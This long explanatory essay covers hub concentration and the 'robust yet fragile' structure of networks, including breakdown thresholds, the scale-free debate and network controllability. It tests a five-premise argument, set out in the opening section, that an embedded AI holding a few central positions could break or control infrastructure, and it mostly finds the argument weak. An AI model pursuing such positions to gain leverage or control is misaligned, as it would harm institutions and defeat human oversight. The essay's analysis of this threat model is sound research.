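# Hub concentration and the robust-yet-fragile structure of real networks

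## Networks, hubs and the argument that few positions are enough

A network is a set of units, called nodes, and the connections between them, called links. Routers joined by cables form a network, as do banks that lend to one another and firms that buy from one another. In many of these networks a few nodes have far more links than the rest, a pattern called hub concentration. A network held together by a few nodes can stay connected after losing many of the others at random, but break apart if someone removes those few. Such networks are usually called "robust yet fragile" because they tolerate common or expected disturbances but are vulnerable to rare or deliberate ones.

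Albert, Jeong and Barabási reported the finding in 2000 in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, which simulated both kinds of loss on model networks and on maps of the internet and the web. *Network Robustness Revisited*, a 2022 review, describes their paper as one of the founding papers of modern network science, and adds that the caveats, though familiar to experts, have had much less attention than the main result. Researchers have since used the mathematics to study power cuts, epidemics and financial crashes.

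A reader might also infer from the headline that whoever controls the few nodes holding a network together controls the network. That possibility is uncomfortable for anyone worried about AI systems at work inside institutions and infrastructure, because a handful of well-placed systems might then be enough to do great harm. Judging this inference requires a few definitions.

### Nodes, links and degree

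The study of networks began with the question of whether anyone could cross all seven bridges of Königsberg without using one twice. In 1735 Leonhard Euler treated the town's four pieces of land as nodes and its bridges as links, and proved that the arrangement of the links made such a walk impossible. Barabási opens the chapter on graph theory in his textbook *Network Science* with this story, and concludes from it that structure alone can limit what anyone in a network is able to do.

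Whether a node is a hub depends on what the person drawing the network chooses to count as a link. The same office staff form one network if the links are working contacts and a different one if the links are friendships, and the best-connected person in one may have few links in the other.

A node's degree is the number of links it has. Each link has two ends, so a network of N nodes and L links has an average degree of 2L/N. The degree distribution gives the share of nodes with exactly k links, for every k, and so carries far more information than the average. The yeast protein network in *Network Science* has 2,018 proteins and 2,930 links, for an average degree of 2.9. Almost half the proteins have a single link, 69% have fewer than three, and one has 92. A node like this, with a degree far above its network's average, is called a hub.

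A component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links, and that no outside node can reach. The yeast network has 185 components. The largest contains 1,647 proteins, about four in five, and the others are tiny. Most research on robustness uses the size of the largest component to judge whether a network is still in one piece. This measure is crude, since two nodes can have a path between them and still have no useful effect on each other, but it is easy to compute and to compare across very different systems.

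### Networks with and without hubs

In the random network model of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. Most nodes therefore have close to the average number of links, and the share with far more falls off exponentially, so hubs almost never occur. *Network Science* compares the result to a highway map, where every city has a few major roads and none has hundreds. On an airline map, by contrast, most airports are tiny, and a few very large ones connect them.

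The standard model of hub-dominated networks, such as airline routes, is the scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with degree k follows a power law, k^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3 for many such networks. Scale-free networks have far more highly connected nodes than random networks do. In a web of a trillion pages with an average of 4.6 incoming links, effectively no page would have a hundred or more incoming links if the links were random, but about four billion would under a power law with γ = 2.1.

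The degree of the largest hub grows only with the logarithm of N if degrees follow an exponential law, but as N^(1/(γ−1)) if they follow a power law. For Hawoong Jeong's 1998 map of 325,729 web pages, the exponential law predicts a largest degree of about 14 and the power law about 95,000. The actual figure was 10,721 incoming links. *Network Science* calls this comparable to the power-law prediction, which is generous because it is about a ninth of that prediction, but it is more than 700 times the exponential one.

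A network can have hubs without being scale-free. The simplest example is a star, in which one central node links to every other node and the others have no links among themselves. Arguments about the importance of hubs therefore don't have to assume a power law, as long as the network has hubs.

Albert and colleagues illustrated the contrast with two small networks that differ only in how their links are arranged. Each has 130 nodes and 215 links, for an average degree of 3.3. In the network with evenly spread links, the five best-connected nodes reach 27% of all nodes, or about 35, in a single step. In the scale-free network, the top five reach more than 60%, or at least 78. These are single examples of each kind, and a node within a hub's reach may not depend on that hub, because it may have other neighbours. Most nodes in the scale-free example, however, have only one or two links, so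 losing one leaves them with at most one other.

A random failure removes nodes by chance, regardless of their place in the network. A targeted attack removes nodes chosen for their importance. The simplest version removes the node with the most links, then the next, and so on. For both, the breakdown threshold is the fraction of nodes whose removal leaves no component comparable in size to the whole network.

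A star network shows how far apart the thresholds for random failure and targeted attack can lie. In a star of a thousand nodes, a random failure has a one in a thousand chance of hitting the centre, and otherwise it removes only one outer node. A targeted removal of the centre isolates every remaining node. The scale-free networks in the simulations of 2000 showed a milder form of the same asymmetry. But according to *Network Science*, an attack also requires someone who knows the network's layout in detail, has the means to strike the hubs, and wants to do harm.

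### The argument in five premises

The step from hubs to power over the whole network needs four more terms. Centrality is any score of how important a node's place in the network is, and degree is the simplest such score. Leverage is the ability of a node's holder to impose losses on others or win better terms from them. A position is a role with access to a node's operations, such as an administrator account or a purchasing function. An embedded AI is an AI system that holds positions inside working institutions or infrastructure. The argument then runs:

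1. Real networks depend on a few hubs.
2. Losing those hubs breaks the network.
3. A node's centrality measures the leverage of whoever holds it.
4. The important nodes can be identified from outside, or with partial knowledge of the network.
5. An embedded AI could come to hold them.

Therefore a small number of positions would be enough for an AI system to do great damage or gain control.

The argument is somewhat persuasive because a quarter of a century of research supports its claims about hubs, and its other premises can seem like common sense. But any one premise can be false while the others are true, and they rest on quite different kinds of evidence: measurements of networks, simulated removals, experiments on bargaining, tests of how useful a partial map is to an attacker, and facts about who gives which permissions to which software.

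A network can send most of its traffic through a hub and still stay connected if that hub is removed. For example, a star of seven nodes has six links, and six more links can join the outer nodes in a ring. The centre still has twice as many links as any other node and provides the shortest route between nodes on opposite sides. If it is removed, the six outer nodes can all reach one another around the ring. *Network Science* uses a reinforced star of this sort to show that protection requires more links, in this case twice as many. Larger networks often have some of this protection already, since losing one hub seldom fragments a network while other hubs remain to hold it together.

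A central position in a network does not always bring leverage, which depends on what the parties want from each other. In a 1983 study of networks in which people trade with one another, Cook and colleagues found that measures of centrality did not predict which members held power in the type of network they examined. Bonacich accepted this finding in *Power and Centrality* (1987) and proposed a broader family of measures, meant to cover both these exceptions and the ordinary cases in which central nodes are powerful.

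An example from lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare shows that a seller's leverage can change with the buyers' alternatives even when the seller's degree stays the same. One seller is linked to two buyers but can trade with only one of them, and the trade creates a gain of 1 for the two parties to divide. The other buyer gets nothing. If the buyer who trades keeps some of the gain, say 0.2, the seller and the excluded buyer could both do better by trading with each other and splitting the gain 0.9 to 0.1. The bargain is stable only when the seller takes the whole gain. If a second seller is linked to the same two buyers, the first seller still has two links, but neither buyer need go without, so the reasoning that gave the seller everything no longer applies.

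An attacker also has to identify the hubs. Removing nodes in strict order of degree, as the simulations do, requires knowing the degree of every node. A network might have hubs whose loss would be fatal and still give an outsider no reliable way to tell which they are. Researchers face this difficulty too. Albert and colleagues had no complete map of the web and worked with a part of it.

We cannot tell from a network's shape whether an embedded AI could come to hold the important nodes. That depends on what organisations let their software do, how they check it, and whether a system could get access that nobody meant to give it. The last of these most concerns writers on AI takeover. A bank may sit at the centre of a lending network and give its software no authority to lend. A count of critical nodes can also overstate or understate the number of positions needed to control them. A single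 administrator account may control a thousand routers, while a payment that needs two signatures takes two positions at a single node.

### Breaking, bargaining and steering

The conclusion that few positions are enough combines three different goals. Breaking a network means removing nodes until no large component is left. Bargaining with it means getting better terms from other nodes by being able to withhold something they need. Steering it means bringing it into a chosen state. Someone who holds these positions and breaks the network also gives up much of the chance to bargain with it, since a threat to cut off a supply no longer works once the supply is gone.

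Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), took an exact definition of steering from control theory. A system is controllable if, whatever state it starts in, someone can choose inputs that bring it to any other state within a limited time. The nodes that must receive independent inputs to make this possible are called driver nodes, and the important number is the size of the smallest set that is sufficient.

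In a star of four nodes, with links that run from the centre to the other three, the number of nodes needed depends on the goal. Breaking the network takes only the centre. Bargaining may also take only the centre if the outer nodes are buyers who compete for a single item and have no other seller, but if each has another source of supply, the centre may have no leverage. Steering takes the centre and any two of the outer nodes. The outer nodes all receive the same signal from the centre, scaled by the strength of their links, so their responses stay in fixed proportion to one another. A signal through the centre therefore can't set two of them to freely chosen values, and two of the three have to be controlled directly.

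The gap between breaking a network and controlling it can be just as wide in real data. Albert and colleagues found that the map of 325,729 web pages fell apart after they removed the 6.7% of pages with the most outgoing links. That is a small fraction but still nearly 22,000 pages, although a better order of removal might need fewer. Liu and colleagues calculated that full control of the same network would require 67.7% of the pages, or about 220,000, as driver nodes. Nudging a system in one direction would require fewer.

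Steering a network does not always take more nodes than breaking it. Liu and colleagues also examined the internal network of a manufacturing organisation, with 77 nodes and 2,228 links, and found that one driver node was enough in principle to steer it, although a network that dense would be very hard to break by removing a handful of nodes. Neither count can substitute for the other. None of the five premises concerns steering, so an argument about controlling a whole system needs a further premise about how the nodes respond to one another. The nodes needed to steer a network may also differ from those needed to break it. In both the model and the real networks that Liu and colleagues studied, driver nodes tended not to be hubs, so a list of the best-connected nodes would be a poor guide for anyone who wanted to steer.

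## Why networks with hubs survive random failure and break under attack

The claim that a network breaks when it loses its hubs first came from computer simulations, and a short calculation explains most of their results. The calculation also shows that one of the published numbers was badly wrong, which made networks with hubs look more unusual than they are.

### The simulations of 2000

Albert and colleagues compared two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, for an average degree of 4. In one, links joined nodes at random. The other grew by preferential attachment, in which nodes arrive one at a time and are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Nodes that gain links early therefore tend to gain more and become hubs, and the degrees follow a power law with an exponent of 3.

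The researchers removed nodes, either at random or in decreasing order of degree. As they did so, they measured the share of nodes in the largest component and the average shortest path length between two nodes, which their letter calls the diameter.

In the network with hubs, randomly removing 5% of the nodes did not change the average path length. Removing the best-connected 5%, or 500 nodes, doubled it. Most nodes in such a network have few links, and few shortest paths run through them, so random removals nearly always hit nodes that matter little. In the random network, paths lengthened steadily and by about the same amount under both kinds of removal.

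After losing a random 18% of its nodes, the network with hubs still had a component of 8,000 nodes, and the fragments that broke off had at most five nodes each. After losing its best-connected 18%, it had only fragments of 1 to 100 nodes. Even a random loss of 45% left a large component, and no fragment had more than 11 nodes.

Two maps of real systems broke even sooner under attack. One showed the internet at the level of domains, each a block of hundreds of routers and computers, with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Randomly removing 2.5% of the domains, more than seven times the failure rate the letter quotes for routers, did not lengthen paths. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length, and the map fell apart at about 3%, or roughly 190 domains. The other map was the sample of 325,729 web pages, which fell apart at the 6.7% already mentioned. The researchers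 ranked its pages by outgoing links because these are visible on the page itself, while counting incoming links requires a map of the whole web. Their attack therefore didn't necessarily start with the pages that receive the most links.

Some of the letter's figures need correcting. *Nature* printed a one-page *Erratum* to it in January 2001, and two of the letter's numbers disagree with *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, the review that Albert and Barabási published in 2002. The smaller disagreement is over the average degree of the internet map. The letter gives 3.4, but its own counts of nodes and links give 3.93, the figure in the review.

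The larger discrepancy concerns the random network, whose breakdown threshold the letter puts at about 0.28 whether nodes are removed at random or in order of degree. This is far too low for random failure. If a random network with an average degree of 4 loses 28% of its nodes at random, the remaining nodes still have 2.9 neighbours each on average, and a random network keeps a large component as long as that average is above one. The formula in the review gives a threshold of 0.75.

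### When a large component exists

The formula comes from considering how far one can explore a network link by link. Suppose that each node has a fixed degree and the links are otherwise random. If a node reached by following a link has, on average, more than one further link, each round of exploration reaches more nodes than the last, and the explored region grows to a sizeable share of the network. If the average is less than one, the exploration dies out after a few steps, and every component is small.

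The node at the end of a link is not a typical node. A node with ten links sits at the end of ten links, so a randomly chosen link is ten times as likely to lead there as to a node with one. With this weighting, the average degree of the node reached is

κ = (mean squared degree) / (mean degree).

One of that node's links is the one just followed, so on average κ − 1 links lead onward. A large component exists when κ − 1 is greater than 1, so κ must be greater than 2. *Network Science* calls this the Molloy-Reed criterion.

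Now remove a fraction f of the nodes at random. Each onward link still leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − f, so the average number of usable onward links falls to (1 − f)(κ − 1). The network breaks when this number reaches 1, which gives the breakdown threshold

f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

Albert and Barabási credit the first calculations of this threshold to Cohen and colleagues and Callaway and colleagues, both in 2000. Cohen's group took a longer route, first calculating the mean degree and mean squared degree of the damaged network. From these, κ becomes (1 − f)κ + f after the damage, and setting this to 2 gives the same formula.

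The formula depends on the network only through κ. Hubs have a large effect on κ because it uses squared degrees. One node with 100 links adds as much to the sum of squared degrees as 10,000 nodes with one link each. Two networks with the same average degree can therefore have very different thresholds.

In a random network with an average degree of 4, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so the mean squared degree is the square of the mean plus the mean, or 16 + 4 = 20. κ is therefore 20/4 = 5, and the threshold is 1 − 1/(5 − 1) = 0.75. For any random network, the threshold is one minus the reciprocal of the average degree, so denser networks tolerate more loss.

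In a scale-free network with a million nodes, an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, the largest hub has about N^(1/(γ−1)) links, which is a million to the power 2/3, or 10,000. If degree is treated as continuous from 1 up to that limit, the mean degree is about 3 and the mean squared degree about 300. So κ is about 100, and the threshold is 1 − 1/99, or about 0.99. About 990,000 of the million nodes would have to fail at random before the network broke apart. The threshold for a random network with the same average degree is 0.67.

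### Exponents below 3, and the limits of size

In a power law, the share of nodes with degree k falls as k^(−γ), but each node's contribution to the mean squared degree rises as k². Nodes with degrees between k and 2k therefore contribute an amount proportional to k^(3−γ). When γ is below 3, this amount grows with k, so the few largest hubs contribute the most. Larger networks have larger hubs, so κ rises without limit as the network grows, and the threshold approaches 1. When γ is above 3, the amount shrinks as k grows, and κ settles at a fixed value.

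For example, with an exponent of 3.5 and a minimum degree of 1, κ levels off at 3 and the threshold at 0.5 as the network grows. A random network with the same average degree, about 1.7, has a threshold of 0.4, so the hubs add little protection.

The hub model of 2000 has an exponent of 3, exactly on the boundary, so κ still grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of the network's size. With 10,000 nodes and a largest degree of around 200, the formula gives a threshold for random failure near 0.9. That is higher than the random network's 0.75, but the contrast is much smaller than the letter's figure of 0.28 suggested.

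For the exponent of 2.5, the formula gives a threshold of 0.89 for a thousand nodes, 0.95 for ten thousand and 0.99 for a million. Hubs in many real networks are also limited in size, because a node can handle only so many links. Callaway and colleagues allowed for this by making the power law fall away exponentially beyond a certain degree. Albert and Barabási report that in this version the threshold stays below 1 even in an infinite network.

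Simulated networks break sooner under random failure than the formula predicts. Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009), in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, generated networks of 100,000 nodes with an exponent of 2.5. The formula predicts that these networks break when a fraction of about 0.98 of their nodes has been removed, but they broke at 0.74. Part of the gap arises because Magnien and colleagues counted a network as broken once its largest component held less than 5% of the original nodes, and in a network with hubs that component shrinks to a small remnant long before the formal threshold. Random networks with the same average degree broke at 0.59, close to their predicted 0.62, so the networks with hubs could lose about 25% more nodes. With an exponent of 3 the advantage was larger, with the networks with hubs breaking at 0.55 and the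 random ones at 0.34.

Much of the tolerance for random failure comes from nodes with a single link, since losing one of them disconnects no other node. At an exponent of 2.5 they make up about 65% of the network. When Magnien and colleagues removed nodes at random from only those with at least two links, the networks broke after losing 29% of their nodes instead of 74%. An attacker who could tell only whether a node had more than one link would therefore do far more damage than random failure.

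### What changes under attack

An attack that removes nodes starting with those of highest degree lowers the maximum degree left in the network and removes the hubs' links, many of which ended at surviving nodes. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2001 how to turn this into a problem about random failure, and Albert and Barabási describe their method. The surviving nodes can be treated as a network with a lower maximum degree that has lost some of its links at random, because in a randomly wired network every survivor's link is equally likely to have ended at a hub.

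The same exponent of 2.5 and minimum degree of 1 give a result that is easy to check by hand. In a very large network, remove the best-connected fraction f of the nodes:

1. The highest remaining degree is K = f^(−2/3).
2. The removed nodes held a share s of all link ends, where s = 1/√K.
3. Each link end on a surviving node therefore loses its partner with probability s.
4. Before that loss, the survivors' own κ is √K, by the same arithmetic that gave 100 for a largest degree of 10,000.
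5. Random loss of links has the same threshold as random loss of nodes, so the network breaks when s = 1 − 1/(√K − 1).

Substituting 1/√K for s turns the last condition into √K + 1/√K = 3. The solution is √K ≈ 2.62, so K is about 7 and f is about 0.056, which means that removing about 5.6% of the nodes is enough to break the network.

In the million-node network, removing the hubs cuts κ from about 100 to 2.6, and the surviving nodes then lose 38% of their link ends. A link disappears if either of the nodes it connects is removed, so the attack deletes about 62% of all links. Removing 5.6% of the nodes at random would delete about 11%. Callaway and colleagues had derived the attack threshold by a more general method, in which a node's probability of survival depends on its degree. An attack sets that probability to zero above a chosen degree.

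An attacker must remove far more than a few hubs to reach the 5.6% threshold. In a network of a million nodes, that is about 56,000 nodes, and the last ones removed have only about seven links, while the largest hub has about 10,000. The number to remove grows in proportion to the network, so a star, which breaks at any size when it loses its central node, is a poor model for this case.

The threshold also depends heavily on the minimum number of links per node. The same equation gives a threshold of about 20% when every node has at least two links, and about 34% when every node has at least three. A node with one link is cut off as soon as its neighbour is removed, but a node with three links usually stays connected through another neighbour. Albert and Barabási report attack thresholds of a few percent across the range of exponents, with the highest near 2.25. The threshold is lower below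 that exponent because the hubs hold more of the links, and lower above it because more of the network lies outside the largest component before the attack begins.

Magnien and colleagues measured an attack threshold of 3.8% in their networks of 100,000 nodes with an exponent of 2.5, somewhat below the predicted 5.6%. Random networks with the same average degree had a threshold of 19%. The hubs therefore cut the attack threshold to about a fifth, while raising tolerance for random failure by only a quarter.

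The gap closes when measured by links lost instead of nodes lost. Both kinds of network in these simulations had lost about 60% of their links when they broke down. Magnien and colleagues conclude that the two are equally robust in terms of links, and that the field's basic results, though true, are much less striking in practice than people generally think. The first conclusion has limits, though, because the network with hubs withstood a random loss of up to 90% of its links. Links attached to hubs matter more than average for keeping the network connected. Which measure is more useful depends on whether an attacker's effort grows with the number of nodes or the number of links removed.

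### The corrected comparison

The attack calculation also applies to networks without hubs. For the random network with an average degree of 4, it gives a threshold of about 0.36, which means removing nearly every node with five or more links. The table compares the letter's thresholds for its two model networks with the theoretical values. The theoretical values for the hub model are approximate because a network that grows by preferential attachment isn't quite randomly wired.

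| Model network (average degree 4) | Nodes removed | Threshold in the 2000 letter | Threshold from theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | by chance | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Random links | by degree | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| With hubs, exponent 3 | by chance | none, apart from a faint sign near 0.75 | about 0.9 |
| With hubs, exponent 3 | by degree | 0.18 | about 0.2 |

The letter's main finding still holds after the correction, but its account of the random network does not. A random network is also about twice as vulnerable to targeted removal as to random removal. Hubs raise that factor to four or five.

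Measurements on real networks vary much more. *Network Science* lists thresholds for ten of them, and counts a network as broken once its largest component falls below 1% of its original size. An email network broke after randomly losing 92% of its nodes, but an attack broke it by removing only 4%. For a network of protein interactions, the figures were 88% and 6%. However, an attack had to remove 76% of the papers in a citation network to break it, and 55% of the actors in a film network. Both networks have a very high average degree, and in a dense enough network the remaining nodes can stay connected without the hubs.

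A power grid in the same list, whose degrees fall off exponentially, broke at 61% under random failure and 20% under attack. The router-level internet map has much larger hubs but a similar attack threshold, 16%, so fragility under attack does not prove that a network has large hubs.

The 16% for routers is also far above the 3% for domains in the letter of 2000. Both figures describe the internet, but they are based on different maps and different definitions of a break. A single percentage for the internet is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which map it came from.

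*Network Science* also describes the network design that best withstands random failure and attack combined, for a given number of links. It has one very large hub, and all the other nodes have the same modest degree. When links are scarce, removing the hub breaks the network apart. With more links, the other nodes form a large component of their own, so removing the hub causes one large loss but leaves that component in place. With still more links, the network's responses to attack and random failure are indistinguishable.

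All these calculations assume that links are random once the degrees are fixed, but in real networks they often aren't. Hubs may link mainly to other hubs, or mainly to nodes with few links. Magnien and colleagues cite a study which found that resilience to random failure depends on this linking pattern as well as on the degrees. Networks that joined nodes of similar degree were very resilient even when κ stayed finite, and networks that joined hubs to nodes with few links could be fragile even when κ grew without limit.

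## Whether real networks have such hubs, and where the hubs sit

The calculations in the last section describe a real network only if its degrees are uneven enough to include hubs and losing those hubs would cut other nodes off. Researchers have argued for two decades about the degrees, mainly about whether they follow a power law. They have studied the position of the hubs less, although two networks with identical degrees can respond to an attack in opposite ways.

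### How common power laws are

In the early years of network science, researchers usually plotted a degree distribution on logarithmic axes and called it a power law if the points fell roughly on a straight line. Holme's commentary on the dispute, *Rare and everywhere* (2019), describes this method as inexact and prone to bias.

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied one statistical procedure to 928 biological, technological, transport, social and information networks. Many of these have several degree distributions. A network with directed links, for example, has one for incoming links and one for outgoing links. Broido and Clauset therefore converted each network into simple versions with a single degree distribution, and graded the original by how many of these versions passed their tests.

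For each simple version, they found the degree above which a power law fitted best and ignored the nodes below it. They then checked whether the remaining degrees could plausibly have come from a power law and whether any of four other distributions fitted them better. The grades overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Grade | What at least half of a network's simple versions must show | Share of networks |
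|---|---|---|
| Not Scale Free | the network meets neither the Super-Weak nor the Weakest grade | 49% |
| Super-Weak | no other distribution fits better than a power law | 46% |
| Weakest | a power law is statistically plausible | 29% |
| Weak | the same, and the power-law part covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | the same, with an exponent between 2 and 3 and no better alternative | 10% |
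| Strongest | as for Strong, but in at least 90% of the simple versions | 4% |

The strongest alternative to the power law was the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution can produce very large hubs, but it isn't scale-free. It fitted better than the power law in 48% of the networks and worse in 12%, and the test was inconclusive in the other 40%. Even the exponential distribution, which hardly ever produces large hubs, fitted better than the power law in 41% of the networks and worse in 33%.

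Technological networks scored best, with 28% in the Strong grade, and no social network reached that grade. All three airport networks were graded Not Scale Free, although an airline map is the textbook illustration of a network with hubs. Fungal growth networks make up 28% of the collection and would not be expected to be scale-free, because they grow across a physical surface. Leaving them out raises the share in the Strongest grade only from 4% to 5%.

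Critics mostly dispute the definition. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) object that it looked for pure power laws, which noisy real processes hardly ever produce. They compare this to expecting falling objects on Earth to move as if there were no friction. Even preferential attachment doesn't produce a pure power law.

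Their own definition constrains only the far end of the distribution and permits any shape at low degrees. The share of nodes with degree above k must equal k^(−α) multiplied by a slowly varying function, such as a logarithm. A function varies slowly if its value at tk divided by its value at k approaches 1 as k grows, for any fixed t. The exponent α is one less than the γ used in the last section.

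Voitalov and colleagues applied three methods of estimating the exponent γ to 115 networks, and called a network power-law if all three estimates were below 5. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks qualified. They acknowledge that the cutoff of 5 is arbitrary. It also includes networks that lack the extreme tolerance of random failure, which appears only when γ is at most 3.

A drawback of a looser definition is that no statistical test can confirm or reject it from finite data. In any network of realistic size, a distribution may look just like a power law or nothing like one, whether or not it satisfies the definition. Voitalov and colleagues make this point, which is why they rely on agreement between their estimates.

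Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tested 185 networks with a method from the physics of phase transitions. If a network is scale-free, random samples of its nodes should have degree distributions of the same shape, except that the tail ends at a lower degree in smaller samples. They sampled a quarter, half and three quarters of each network's nodes and measured how well the rescaled distributions coincided. Of the 185 networks, 27% passed strongly, 23% passed weakly, and 50% failed.

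Among computer networks, 77% met at least the weak standard, as did 70% of biological networks, but only 31% of social networks and two of the twelve infrastructure networks, which were mostly road and flight networks, did so. Serafino and colleagues suggest that few infrastructure networks met the standard possibly because each connection is expensive. The method can't always distinguish a power law from rival distributions, though, since log-normal networks with very uneven degrees also passed.

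Holme describes a disagreement over what "scale-free" means. Some researchers use it for an ideal that a network would approach if it kept growing by the same rules, so a finite network can fail a test and still count, while others think the term has to describe the network that actually exists. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, similarly attributes the long disputes over statistical laws mainly to differences in method and interpretation, and less to new data.

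A recent result also weakens confidence in the estimated exponents. To fit a power law, a program first chooses the degree at which the tail begins. Many nodes may have exactly that degree, and some programs keep only part of this tied group, so the estimated exponent depends on how many they keep. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, applied such a program to 3,440 degree distributions from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 9.9% of them, changing the number of tied nodes kept could move γ across 3, which changes whether κ, the quantity that sets the threshold for random failure, would level off or grow without limit.

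Broido and Clauset used a different fit that keeps tied nodes together, so this instability doesn't apply directly to their results. But Wang found that the two kinds of fit put γ on opposite sides of 3 in 10.6% of cases, and that keeping tied nodes together still leaves a bias in networks grown by preferential attachment. Larger networks reduce the problem only slowly. In one simulated setting, 95% confidence intervals contained the true exponent only 52% of the time for networks of ten thousand nodes and 58% for a million.

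### A heavy tail is enough

The argument about hubs and power can hold despite most of this dispute, because fragility under attack requires a heavy tail but not a power law. In a heavy tail, the share of nodes with very high degree falls off more slowly than an exponential. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) likewise argues that central hubs can occur only if degrees vary greatly around their mean, but that the variation need not follow a power law.

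The formula for random failure shows why. Let CV, the coefficient of variation, be the standard deviation of the degrees divided by their mean. Then

κ = (mean degree) × (1 + CV²),

so two networks with the same mean and the same CV have the same threshold for random failure, whatever the shape of their distributions.

For example, take a network with an average degree of 4 whose degrees follow a log-normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm of the degree. About half its nodes have no more than two links, and the largest hub among 10,000 nodes has about 100. Its κ is about 10.9, so the network breaks after losing about 90% of its nodes at random. The attack calculation from the last section gives a threshold of about 19%, reached by removing the nodes with six or more links. The hub model of 2000 has almost the same thresholds, about 90% and 20%, even though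 this network is not scale-free.

The exact shape of the tail does matter for claims about very large networks. The prediction that a big enough network can lose almost all its nodes at random depends on κ growing without limit. Broido and Clauset examined a closely related ratio, the mean squared degree divided by the square of the mean degree, which should rise steeply with network size if most networks are scale-free with exponents between 2 and 3. Instead, the ratio varied enormously, and networks of a few hundred nodes often had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. Where the ratio did rise with size, it rose more slowly than predicted.

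According to Holme, knowing whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters far more than knowing whether a power law fits it, a principle he thinks most of his colleagues already followed. By that standard, many networks in the surveys still lack the necessary hubs, including most road networks. So only some kinds of network depend on a few hubs, and anyone who assumes that a particular network does has to measure its degrees.

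### Four networks with the same degrees

A degree distribution leaves out where the links lead. In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) showed why this matters with four small networks that have exactly the same degrees, which follow a power law. In some of them the best-connected nodes hold the network together, while in another they sit at the edge, where losing one cuts off only its own users.

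Doyle and colleagues compared the four networks using S(g), a score between 0 and 1 for how much hubs link to other hubs. To calculate it, they multiplied the degrees of the two nodes joined by each link, added up these products, and divided the total by the highest total that any connected network with the same degrees could reach.

A network of seven nodes with degrees 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 illustrates the score. If the two nodes of degree 3 link directly to each other, the degree products add up to 26, the highest possible total, so S(g) is 1. If the node of degree 2 sits between them instead, the total is 24 and S(g) is 24/26, or about 0.92. The score can fall much further in larger networks with bigger hubs.

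In the network that Doyle and colleagues call SFnet, the hubs are linked to one another as much as the network's degrees permit, so its S(g) is 1.0. A second network, typical of those grown by preferential attachment, scores 0.61. BADnet, a deliberately poor design built along a chain of nodes, scores 0.33. HOTnet, a simplified version of Abilene, which was then the backbone of an American academic network, scores 0.34. BADnet and HOTnet have nearly the same score but differ greatly in quality, so a low S(g) doesn't guarantee a good design.

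Doyle and colleagues then compared how much traffic SFnet and HOTnet could carry. They assumed that the traffic between any two end users is proportional to the product of their demands, sent it along the shortest paths, and raised the total until some router reached its capacity. HOTnet carried 5.76 × 10^11 bits per second, about 118 times SFnet's 4.89 × 10^9. In SFnet, most traffic must pass through a few hubs, which reach capacity while the other routers are almost idle.

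The researchers also removed routers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss did the most harm, and rerouted traffic within the capacity of the remaining routers. SFnet was fragile to the loss of its hubs, consistent with the simulations of 2000. HOTnet lost little by comparison, and even after substantial damage it carried more traffic than the intact SFnet. The most harmful routers to lose in HOTnet were core routers with few links, so an attacker who began with the most connected routers would have chosen the wrong ones.

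### Why well-connected routers sit at the edge

HOTnet is a toy network built to perform well, and it shows only that a network with a power-law degree distribution can be robust. The claim that the internet resembles HOTnet depends on engineering arguments.

A router can process only so much data per second, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones, but not many fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive to install and run, so operators have reason to combine the traffic of many users onto as few of them as possible. These limits lead to a core of routers with a few very fast links each. Routers with many links belong near the edge, where they gather slow connections from homes and offices.

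Abilene followed this pattern. Its backbone was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 American cities, with no hubs in its core. Abilene published the specifications of every router and link, so this description doesn't depend on indirect measurement. Doyle and colleagues report that regional academic networks and commercial providers fitted the same pattern, though commercial providers don't allow anyone to publish the same detail.

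A network like HOTnet, with the arrangement that engineers choose, is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Doyle and colleagues repeatedly picked two links at random and swapped their ends, which leaves every node's degree unchanged. The swaps quickly ruined HOTnet's performance but hardly improved SFnet's. Conclusions from models that assemble networks at random may therefore not carry over to networks that somebody designed.

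The name HOTnet refers to highly optimized tolerance, a framework that Carlson and Doyle proposed earlier. It treats a complex system as the product of design or evolution under constraints, with trade-offs between performance, cost and tolerance of an expected source of trouble. Models of this kind often produce power laws without preferential attachment. They also suggest that a system can be robust yet fragile because protecting it against expected disturbances leaves it exposed to others that its design did not allow for, whereas the scale-free account attributes the fragility to hubs.

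### How much the placement of hubs matters

Hub placement can also be studied in networks that, like most, aren't as carefully designed as an internet backbone. *Exactly scale-free scale-free networks* (Zhang, Small and Judd, 2013) compares networks grown by preferential attachment with networks sampled uniformly from all connected networks with a given power-law distribution of links per node. Each network had 2,000 nodes. When every node had at least two links, the uniformly sampled networks withstood the removal of about ten times as many of their best-connected nodes as the grown networks did.

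They attribute the difference to where preferential attachment places its hubs. The hubs are the oldest nodes and are closely linked to one another, and later nodes with few links tend to attach directly to them. Removing the hubs therefore destroys the core and also disconnects these later nodes. Hubs are more spread out in the evenly drawn networks.

The factor of ten is probably too high as a general estimate. The calculation in the last section also assumed random wiring, and its attack threshold for the hub model of 2000 was close to the one Albert and colleagues measured on a grown network. If growth alone made networks ten times more fragile, the two figures should be far apart. Zhang and colleagues matched the fitted exponent of the grown networks but not their exact degrees. They also describe their measure both as the point where the network becomes disconnected and as the point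 where its largest component collapses, which can come much later.

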